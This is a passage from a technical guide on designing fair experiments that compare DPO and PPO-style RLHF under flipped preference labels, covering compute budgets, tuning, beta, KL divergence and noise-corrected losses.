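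Suppose a reward model trained with 40% of its labels flipped correctly ranks 78% of the policy's response pairs on old prompts and 84% on new ones, while one trained on clean labels correctly ranks 90% on both. Adding new prompts would then help PPO only in the noisy condition, which would shrink its robustness loss without any change to the reward model. New prompts could also increase the robustness loss if they cover topics that the reward model handles badly.

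The simplest solution is to restrict PPO to the prompts in the labeled pairs. Alternatively, the experimenter can give DPO the extra prompts too, by sampling two responses to each from the starting policy, using the reward model to choose the winner, and adding these pairs to DPO's data. To measure the effect of the prompts themselves, the experimenter should train PPO once on old prompts and once on an equal number of new ones, so that the new prompts don't also add updates.

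### Larger reward models

A larger reward model may need fewer pairs to learn a preference, so it could average out flipped labels that a smaller one would partly follow. But it also has more capacity to memorize the flipped labels. Which effect is stronger depends on the data and training, so size isn't a proxy for robustness.

If the policy and value model each have $N$ parameters and the reward model has $M$, PPO uses about $18N+2M$ floating-point operations per generated token. With a 13-billion-parameter policy, replacing a reward model of the same size with a 70-billion-parameter one increases PPO's compute by 44%. Training the larger reward model takes 5.4 times as much compute as training the smaller one.

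The main comparison should use the same base model for the policy and the reward model. PPO-style RLHF will still train more parameters in total, because it trains three networks and DPO trains one. However, tripling the size of the DPO policy to compensate would change the model that people eventually use and make the comparison harder to interpret.

To test the effect of reward model size, the experimenter can train a small and a large reward model on both clean and flipped labels, and use each with PPO and with relabeled DPO. If the larger model reduces the robustness loss for both methods, the improvement comes from its better labels or scores, not from anything specific to PPO.

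### An ablation of data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) measured how much several of these choices matter. It compared 14 preference datasets using DPO, trained 13-billion-parameter policies with both DPO and PPO on the same data, and then varied PPO's reward model and prompts.

Better preference data helped most, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters improved math results by up to 5%, but made little difference elsewhere. Unlabeled prompts that resembled the test questions helped when the goal was better math, but hardly changed overall performance.

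A larger reward model could improve math performance twice as much as switching from DPO to PPO. Someone comparing DPO with PPO guided by the 70-billion-parameter reward model could easily credit PPO with a gain that came from the reward model's size.

Ivison and colleagues didn't flip labels at known rates, so none of these figures is a robustness loss. Their datasets differ in topic and in who wrote the responses, as well as in how many labels are wrong. Their finding that data quality is important therefore doesn't show how much label noise matters or which method is more robust to it.

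### Operations and hours

The training schedules in that study also differed, with DPO running for three epochs and the reward model and PPO for one each. If all responses were equally long and PPO made one pass over one response per prompt, PPO-style RLHF would need a third fewer operations than DPO by the formula above. But it took three days and 10 hours, compared with 9 hours for DPO. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's time.

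Generation makes up only a tenth of the operations in the $20N$ estimate, but it takes a much larger share of the time because the policy generates one token at a time, and the hardware has to read all of its weights at each decoding step. In *Unlocking the Critic*, generation was 11% of the estimated operations and took 181 of the 582 seconds in a typical PPO step, or 31%.

The gap in GPU-hours between PPO and DPO depends heavily on software. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), PPO took 730 GPU-hours and the offline methods took 65, but the researchers acknowledged that their PPO system wasn't fully optimized.

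The compute used per step also doesn't determine how long a method takes to reach a good policy. On the task where shorter responses were always better, Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours to reach a solution that took offline DPO 1.3 hours. With the heavily skewed preference data, offline DPO finished in 0.12 hours but reached a worse policy.

### More compute with flipped labels

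An experiment with flipped labels shows that extra compute doesn't necessarily protect a policy from label noise. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on dialogue data that a gold judge had relabeled. Their paper, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compares plain DPO with two methods that use a reward model of the same size, trained on the same pairs.

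One was iterative DPO, which is similar to arm D. In each of its three rounds, the policy generated several responses per prompt and trained on the pair that the reward model scored furthest apart. The other was their own method, DP3O, a softer version of arm B. It kept the original responses and trained the policy on a mixture of the original labels and the reward model's preference probabilities.

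| Method | Training time without flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Win rate, 45% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.92 hours | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| DP3O | 1.55 hours | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 hours | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% |

Each win rate is the average of two, one against the starting policy and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

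Iterative DPO used a separate reward model, fresh responses and more compute, taking nearly three times as long as plain DPO. It was the best method with clean labels but was less robust to label noise than plain DPO. It lost 18 points at a 30% flip rate and 61 points at 45%, while plain DPO lost 14 and 26.

With 30% flips, the extra rounds raised the win rate from 40.85% after the first round to 54.40% after the third. With 45% flips, they lowered it from 19.34% to 11.33%. More training helped only when the reward model was accurate enough. Choosing the most extreme pair by the reward model's scores may also have favored its largest mistakes.

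With 30% of labels flipped, DP3O lost only 8 points, so a reward model did reduce the damage when the policy used the reward model's probabilities and stayed with the original responses. With 45% flipped, DP3O lost 28 points, slightly more than plain DPO.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai also tested whether each scorer could memorize randomly flipped labels. With the same base network and optimization settings, the implicit reward memorized them completely, while the explicit reward model did no better than chance. This directly supports the idea that a separate reward model resists wrong labels, although the same settings may not suit both losses equally. The result for iterative DPO shows that a scorer's resistance to memorizing errors doesn't guarantee a robust policy.

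The experiment did not test PPO, which might have used the same reward model more safely, for example because it applies the KL penalty to its own samples.

### Four meanings of an equal budget

Researchers may describe two methods as having an "equal budget" when only one of these is equal:

| What is equal | What the comparison measures | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Performance for the same annotation effort | Compute, prompts and model size |
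| Compute | Performance for the same number of operations | Generated responses and passes over wrong labels |
| Generated responses | Performance for the same amount of sampling | Response length, updates and operations |
| KL divergence | Performance at the same distance from the reference policy | Everything the method used to get there |

A study of label noise has to give both methods the same labels, because the errors are in the labels, but it may not be able to match both compute and KL divergence from the reference policy. Flipped labels shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores, so PPO may need more updates or a smaller β to move as far from the reference policy as it did with clean labels. Matching KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did in their comparison of online and offline training, can therefore require unequal compute. If the study matches compute instead, the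 policies can end up at different distances from the reference.

Counting responses can also give a different ranking from counting operations. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which test small random changes to a model's weights instead of calculating gradients. Evolution strategies generated 4.69 times as many responses, but GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations because its responses were longer and it used $10N$ operations per token, compared with $2N$ for evolution strategies.

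Changing the maximum response length can also change which training method looks better, so *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) states the limit for every result.

Matching compute by operations or by GPU-hours sometimes leads to similar conclusions. *SOPO* (2026), which trains models to find unsupported statements in text, compares its method with a 632-step GRPO run. The method had used as many operations as that run by step 531 and as many GPU-hours by step 571. It led by 3.47 points at step 531 and 3.25 at step 571.

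### Matching rollouts

A rollout is one response generated during training. On two of the three prompt sets in the GRPO study described earlier, Chaudhry gave each method exactly 19,200 rollouts. Fine-tuning discarded the wrong and duplicate answers and trained on the rest for several epochs, while GRPO trained once on all of its rollouts.

| Prompts | Method | Rollouts used in training | Training tokens | Updates |
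|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fine-tuning | 13,834 | 47.2 million | 6,920 |
| Easy | GRPO | 19,200 | 12.4 million | 300 |
| Mixed difficulty | Fine-tuning | 7,961 | 15.9 million | 1,992 |
| Mixed difficulty | GRPO | 19,200 | 23.0 million | 300 |

GRPO had no KL penalty here, so it used about $8N$ operations per token, $2N$ to generate it and $6N$ to train on it. Fine-tuning used $6N$ per training token, plus the operations to draw its samples once at the start. Excluding that initial sampling, GRPO used about a third as many operations as fine-tuning on the easy prompts and nearly twice as many on the mixed ones.

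GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy prompts and 9.2 on the mixed ones. Because the lead was similar in both cases, extra compute is an unlikely explanation. On the third prompt set, where GRPO led by 10.9 points, it had 19,200 rollouts and fine-tuning had 14,016. The matched results suggest that these extra rollouts weren't responsible for most of that lead. (These totals exclude tuning runs.)

### When a larger budget makes the baseline worse

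*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports resource use in unusual detail for three online methods, XPO, INPO and the paper's own DENPO. All three train on new response pairs ranked by a reward model, but DENPO also trains a second policy to find informative responses. Each round used the same 20,000 prompts.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Judge evaluations per prompt | Generated tokens per round | GPU-hours per round | Updates per round |
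|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 16 | 16 | 100 million | 12.54 | 217 |
| INPO | 8 | 20 | 54 million | 7.17 | 109 |
| DENPO | 8 | 16 | 68 million | 15.92 | 311 |

XPO generated the most text, INPO needed the most judge evaluations, and DENPO took the most GPU time. With equal numbers of responses, DENPO used more than twice as many GPU-hours as INPO.

After three rounds, the best version of DENPO won 58.33% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, and the best version of INPO won 53.69%. To match DENPO's GPU-hours, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for three more rounds. That run then won only 45.56% of comparisons, while the corresponding DENPO run won 57.88%.

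DENPO's lead grew because INPO had deteriorated. INPO's best earlier checkpoint had a win rate of 54.04%, and DENPO leads that checkpoint by less than 4 points. Comparisons should therefore treat a compute limit as a maximum and use a validation set to choose the checkpoint. Forcing the method that needs less compute to use the whole budget can make it look worse than it is.

### How large the budget is

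Even a matched comparison may apply only at one scale. Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, compared online and offline DPO for a model that predicts protein structures. They gave both methods the same number of evaluations by an oracle, a program that scores predicted structures. The difference in results was negligible with 100 evaluations and large with 500 or more.

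The study's online version received new, correct scores for its latest predictions. PPO-style RLHF with a fixed reward model doesn't receive such scores, so its advantage might grow more slowly or disappear. Still, results from a noise experiment with only 1,000 pairs might not hold for 100,000.

An experimenter can make several comparisons from the same runs by saving checkpoints and recording the total operations, GPU-hours, generated responses and KL divergence for each. But many schedules lower the learning rate toward zero by the end of training, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run may be worse than the final policy from a run planned to be half as long. For each of the budgets that matter most, each method needs one complete run with clean labels and another with flipped labels.

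## Giving both methods equal tuning, regularization and stopping rules

Two methods with the same compute, prompts and model size can still differ in how carefully someone chose their settings. This matters for robustness because the best settings for clean labels are often not the best for flipped ones. Here is an invented example of one method at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 40% flips |
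|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 68% |
| Medium | 78% | 66% |
| High | 80% | 58% |

An experimenter who picks the best learning rate on clean labels and keeps it measures a robustness loss of 22 points. Picking the rate again with 40% of labels flipped reduces the loss to 12 points, and using the low rate throughout, perhaps because a published recipe did, reduces it to 6. Retuning PPO at each flip rate while leaving DPO on its clean settings can by itself make PPO look 10 points more robust.

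Picking the best result from a search also overstates how good that setting is. Suppose nine settings are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1.6 points. The best of the nine will look about 2.4 points better than it is, on average. This inflation cancels out of the robustness loss if the search is equally wide at both flip rates and the runs vary equally. But runs with noisy labels may vary more, as DPO's temporary dip at step 400 in the movie review experiment suggests, and then picking the best result inflates the win rate more in the noisy condition.

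### How far tuning moved PPO

Xu and colleagues started with a plain version of PPO that used 64 responses per batch, and made three changes one after another:

- Advantage normalization: the advantage is how much better a response did than the value model predicted. The code rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which keeps the size of the updates steady.
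- Larger batches: the default in their final setup is 512 responses.
- A moving-average reference policy: the reference slowly follows the policy during training instead of staying fixed.

They tested the changes on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model and on programming with a 34-billion-parameter model. A separate reward model scored the dialogue responses, and the programming columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts.

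| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
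| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Plain DPO | 0.611 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Tuning hardly mattered on dialogue, where PPO led plain DPO by 0.095 before the changes and by 0.107 after them. On programming, plain PPO solved about half as many introductory problems as iterative DPO, but adding advantage normalization alone put PPO ahead.

Xu and colleagues searched hyperparameters less widely for DPO than for PPO. They fixed DPO's learning rate, tried several batch sizes and reported the best result. On dialogue, they trained DPO for two epochs and PPO for five, and their appendix describes choosing the best validation checkpoint for PPO but not for DPO. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, searched more widely for the offline methods in their comparison of online and offline methods.

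None of these runs had added label flips, so they don't show how the three changes affect robustness. The moving reference could affect it a lot, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point when the reference is fixed, but mainly limits how fast it moves when the reference moves too. Anyone who uses a moving reference should still measure KL divergence from the starting policy.

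### Choosing β under label noise

As explained earlier, label flips shrink the gaps between learned scores in both pipelines, so in the ideal case a β chosen on clean labels keeps the policy closer to the reference when labels are noisy.

To move the policy as far as it would have moved with clean labels, an experimenter would have to reduce β by the same factor as the gap:

| Labelers who prefer the better response | β, clean labels | β needed at 20% flips | β needed at 40% flips |
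|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.009 |

No single β suits every pair, but at 40% flips all of these pairs need one at least five times smaller.

Keeping β fixed may cost the two methods different amounts. Halving every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, and a 20% flip rate roughly halves the gap for a 90% preference. Xu and colleagues tested several values of β without added flips:

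| β | PPO, dialogue | DPO, dialogue | PPO, programming | DPO, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | Impossible | 13.0% | Impossible |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 14.9% | 12.3% |

Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's result on dialogue by 0.089 and DPO's by only 0.014. If label flips halved the learned scores in that experiment, PPO might look much less robust simply because nobody had lowered β. On programming, the same change made little difference to either method. These are single results with no measure of spread across seeds, so they give a reason to test β but not a reliable estimate of its effect.

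The table also shows that β works differently in the two methods. PPO can train with β at 0 because clipping still limits each update, but DPO can't because its predicted preference would be 50% for every pair, whatever the policy did.

With real data, DPO may even need a larger β when labels are noisy. The ideal case assumes unlimited labels, whereas most datasets have one label per pair. A flexible policy can keep lowering its loss by widening the implicit reward gap in favor of the response labeled as preferred, even if the label is wrong. With a larger β, a smaller change in the policy's probabilities produces the same gap, so fitting a wrong label does less damage.

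*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained a model with DPO on pairs that the model had judged itself, often unreliably. With β at 0.1, the model got 5.06% of problems right on the first attempt. The best configuration had a β of 5 and got 13.56%. The paper suggests that noisy pairs are the likely reason a higher β worked better, but this sweep includes no clean labels to compare with. Because 5 was the highest value tried, the best β may be higher.

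The best β also depends on where the noise enters. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) mixed rejected responses into the supervised fine-tuning data and left the DPO pairs unchanged. The best β fell as the share of rejected responses rose, which the paper attributes to the policy having to search further from a worse starting point. Flipping labels before fine-tuning on the chosen responses adds noise to both the fine-tuning data and the DPO pairs, which could push the best β in opposite directions.

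### Performance across KL divergence

One way around the problem is to compare policies at several distances from the reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO under different KL penalties, using a larger reward model as the gold judge. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty acted like stopping earlier. They warn that the result could be sensitive to PPO's other settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

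They fitted the gold score with

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The score rises until $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls.

DPO has a similar curve, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarization with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. For all three methods, GPT-4 win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. The formula above fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The smallest model moved furthest and deteriorated soonest. At the same β, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO, so equal β doesn't mean equal regularization, even among methods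 without a reward model.

An invented example shows what a single setting can hide:

| KL divergence | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 57% |
| 20 | 66% | 58% |
| 40 | 64% | 52% |

Suppose that, with a fixed β, the policy ends at a KL divergence of 20 when trained on clean labels and 5 when trained on flipped ones, and that it scores 12 points lower with the flipped labels. At an equal divergence of 20, the gap is only 8 points, which is also the gap between the peaks of the two score curves. The other 4 points come from the policy trained on flipped labels stopping too early, which a smaller β or longer training could fix.

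Matching KL divergence between PPO and DPO is harder to justify. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO used far more KL divergence than picking the best of several responses, and they advise against using it to compare how much different methods have optimized. A policy can change its wording a lot without getting better or worse. It's safer to compare each method's curve under noisy labels with its own curve under clean labels, and then compare the drops in performance between methods.

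### Epochs and memorized labels

DPO often makes more passes over the labels than the reward model does. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained their reward model for one epoch and DPO for five. They didn't flip any labels, but in a noise experiment this schedule would give DPO far more opportunity than the reward model to memorize wrong labels.

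Training the reward model for only one epoch may not hurt it much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training a small reward model for four epochs instead of one didn't change the gold score, while one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. Their labels always matched the gold judge, so memorizing them did no obvious harm, but extra epochs could do harm when some labels are flipped.

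The experimenter can separate the effect of the epochs from that of the scorer by training the reward model and the DPO policy for both one epoch and several. Because the experimenter knows which labels are flipped, it's also possible to measure memorization directly:

$$M=\text{agreement with flipped training labels}-\text{error rate on clean held-out pairs}$$

A scorer that is right on 85% of held-out pairs would agree with about 15% of the flipped training labels without memorizing any of them. If it agrees with 45%, the extra 30 points are $M$. The held-out pairs should be about as difficult as the training pairs. If the reward model's advantage disappears when both scorers have the same $M$, its shorter training is a likely explanation for that advantage.

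Training both methods for the same number of epochs doesn't guarantee that they stop at equally good points. In the summarization experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, most runs with a weak constraint reached their best win rate after only 25% of the first epoch. A team that saves one checkpoint per epoch would miss those peaks.

### Choosing checkpoints

The obvious validation measures are unreliable for both methods. For DPO, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between ranking accuracy and win rate among models of the same size, and training loss predicted win rate no better. Their explanation also applies to noisy labels. If a dataset contains the same pair twice, once with each response marked as preferred, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy has changed the probabilities of the two responses by the same factor. The loss is therefore the same whether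 the policy still writes each response half the time or has almost stopped writing both in favor of other responses.

For PPO, over-optimization makes the training reward model's score a poor guide to policy quality. Choosing the reward model by its accuracy isn't fully reliable either. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that a moderate KL penalty strengthened the correlation between reward model accuracy and PPO policy quality, while a larger one weakened it. The same accuracy check may work better at one KL penalty (β) than at another.

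The experimenter should save the same number of checkpoints for both methods and score each one on the responses it generates to the same validation prompts. If the validation labels are clean, a clean judge can score these responses, as long as the final test uses different prompts. If the labels are noisy, the experimenter can train one validation reward model on held-out pairs that include flipped labels, and use it for both methods. This model may share some biases with PPO's reward model, so the experimenter should also report results at a stopping point fixed in advance.

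Giving only one method a clean stopping rule confounds the comparison. Janiak and colleagues used a published PPO recipe and tuned only its KL penalty, keeping the divergence below 6 because false refusals on the evaluation set rose steeply beyond that point. They report a β of 0.1 for DPO and no similar limit. In a noise experiment, such a limit could stop PPO before it learned much from the wrong labels, while DPO kept learning from them.

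### Noise-corrected losses for both methods

Changing the loss is another way to handle flipped labels, and it works the same way in both pipelines. Let Δ be the score of the response labeled as preferred minus the score of the other, using explicit scores for a reward model and implicit rewards for DPO. The ordinary loss in both cases is $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$.

The conservative loss treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

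$$\ell_{\mathrm{c}}(\Delta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

The unbiased loss subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{r}}(\Delta)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With implicit rewards, these losses give cDPO and rDPO. When applied to explicit scores, they train the reward model, and the pipeline becomes cPPO or rPPO, though the PPO stage doesn't change.

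To see why the second loss is unbiased, average it over a possible flip. A correct label has probability 1 − ε and a flipped one, which reverses the sign of Δ, has probability ε. The $\ell(-\Delta)$ terms cancel, and the coefficient of $\ell(\Delta)$ is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}=1$$

On average, the corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones.

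The two corrections have very different effects on the learned scores. For a pair in which 90% of labelers prefer the better response, these are the ideal gaps with unlimited data:

| Loss | Clean labels | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Conservative | 2.20 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Unbiased | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The conservative loss shrinks the gap a second time. It helps when data is limited because it stops rewarding a wider gap once Δ reaches $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ (0.41 when 40% of labels are flipped), which limits how strongly a scorer can memorize a wrong label.

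The unbiased loss has the opposite weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair in the gradient. When 40% of labels are flipped, the added weight is 2, while the ordinary weight never exceeds 1. Training keeps pushing the scorer strongly toward every label, right or wrong, even after the scorer has fit it. A flexible network can lower this loss without limit by memorizing the dataset, so the stopping point matters more than usual.

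Correcting for label noise in only one pipeline can change which method wins. In the movie review experiment with 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO led plain PPO by 0.10. Using the unbiased loss only for PPO would put PPO ahead by 0.06, while using it only for DPO would widen DPO's lead to 0.21. The conservative loss raised PPO's score but lowered DPO's.

Correcting only one method for label noise also changes how strongly it is regularized. With 40% of labels flipped and the same β, the ideal gap for the pair above is about five times smaller under the conservative loss than under the ordinary loss, so a cDPO policy would stay much closer to its reference than a plain PPO policy would. The experimenter should therefore run plain, conservative and unbiased versions of both methods, and choose β separately for each.

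### Estimating the flip rate

Both corrections, rDPO and cDPO, need a value for ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows ε, but they didn't know it for their dialogue experiment. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with rDPO, kept 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and then used 0.1 for cDPO too. rDPO therefore got four tuning trials while plain DPO got none of its own, and the choice of ε relied on test labels.

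Another way to estimate the flip rate ε is to have a trusted judge relabel a random sample. If the judge disagrees with 20% of 200 labels, the 95% interval for ε is about 14.5% to 25.5%. The unbiased loss is so sensitive to ε that even this fairly narrow range matters. If the true rate is 20%, the learned gap for a 90% preference should be 2.20, but an estimate of 14.5% would give 1.6 and one of 25.5% would give 4.6. With an estimate of 26% or more, the loss has no minimum for this pair even with unlimited data, so the gap would keep growing.

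The 200 trusted labels could also help choose a checkpoint, a learning rate or β for plain DPO or plain PPO, so every arm should have access to them, including the arms that don't need ε. If the experimenter flipped the labels and gives both corrected methods the exact flip rate, the results show the best case for correction. A realistic test would give both methods the same imperfect estimate.

### Rules for dividing the tuning effort

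Giving each method the same number of trials favors DPO, because PPO has more settings to tune. With three values each for the learning rate, β and number of epochs, 27 trials cover every combination for DPO. If PPO has seven important settings, the same 27 trials cover about 1% of its 2,187 combinations. Giving each method the same compute favors DPO even more, because a PPO run uses more of it. Both rules can still be useful for showing what a developer with that budget could achieve, but neither gives the best possible result for each method.

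It also matters whether the settings stay fixed as the flip rate changes. Let $J(\varepsilon,h)$ be performance at flip rate ε with settings $h$, let $h_0$ be the best settings for clean labels and $h_\varepsilon$ the best for noisy ones. Then

$$L_{\text{fixed}}-L_{\text{retuned}}=J(\varepsilon,h_\varepsilon)-J(\varepsilon,h_0)\ge 0$$

The fixed loss applies to a developer who doesn't know that the labels are noisy, and the retuned loss to one who knows and can adjust. With a perfect search, retuning can only reduce the loss, so an experimenter who retunes just one method gives it an advantage. It's best to report both losses for both methods.

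In the 2026 GRPO study, Chaudhry instead searched hyperparameters only for fine-tuning, the method expected to lose. The 27 search runs covered three learning rates and three training lengths on each of three prompt sets, while GRPO used one published recipe. GRPO still won, and the search made poor tuning of fine-tuning a much less likely explanation. If GRPO had lost, the result would have been ambiguous, because nobody had tuned it for the task.

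The rule of giving the wider search to the method expected to do worse is less suitable for comparing robustness. A badly tuned PPO run can look robust because it has hardly moved from the starting policy, as probably happened in the GRPO comparison by Wang and colleagues. Leaving PPO untuned could therefore make it look more robust. Someone who expects PPO to be more robust can still give DPO the wider search, but should first make sure that PPO performs well with clean labels.

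In Chaudhry's study, "untuned" can mean that somebody else did the search earlier, since a published recipe already benefits from one. The sweep chose settings using accuracy on 100 validation problems. That accuracy has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the chosen settings may not have been the best of the nine for each prompt set.

### A small search plan

For a comparison at 0% and 40% flips, a reasonable plan is to give each method 12 search runs at each flip rate. DPO's runs test four learning rates with three values of β. For PPO, three runs choose the reward model's learning rate, and nine test three policy learning rates with three values of β. The search can start with β values of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, because the ideal case suggests that PPO may need a β about five times smaller at 40% flips, while DPO may need a larger one. If the best value is at the edge of the range, both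 methods should get another value beyond it.

The final runs use three new seeds, so a lucky search run can't decide the result:

| Stage | DPO policies | Reward models | PPO policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with clean labels | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Search with 40% flips | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Clean settings, clean labels | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clean settings, 40% flips | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Retuned settings, 40% flips | 3 | 3 | 3 |
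| Total | 33 | 15 | 27 |

Every run should save checkpoints several times in the first epoch, at the same fractions of training for both methods. A constant learning rate after warm-up makes these checkpoints easier to compare. If 60 policies are too many, the team can take the learning rates from published recipes and search only over β. That takes 30 policies and 8 reward models, but the results depend on how well the published rates suit noisy labels.

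The published results should include:

- every setting tried for each method, including failed runs and any values added later;
- the chosen settings at each flip rate, the labels or judge used to choose them, and the number of clean labels this took;
- the fixed and retuned robustness losses, with the spread across the final seeds;
- win rate against KL divergence from the original starting policy for all saved checkpoints;
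- the number of epochs for each scorer, and how many flipped training labels it memorized.
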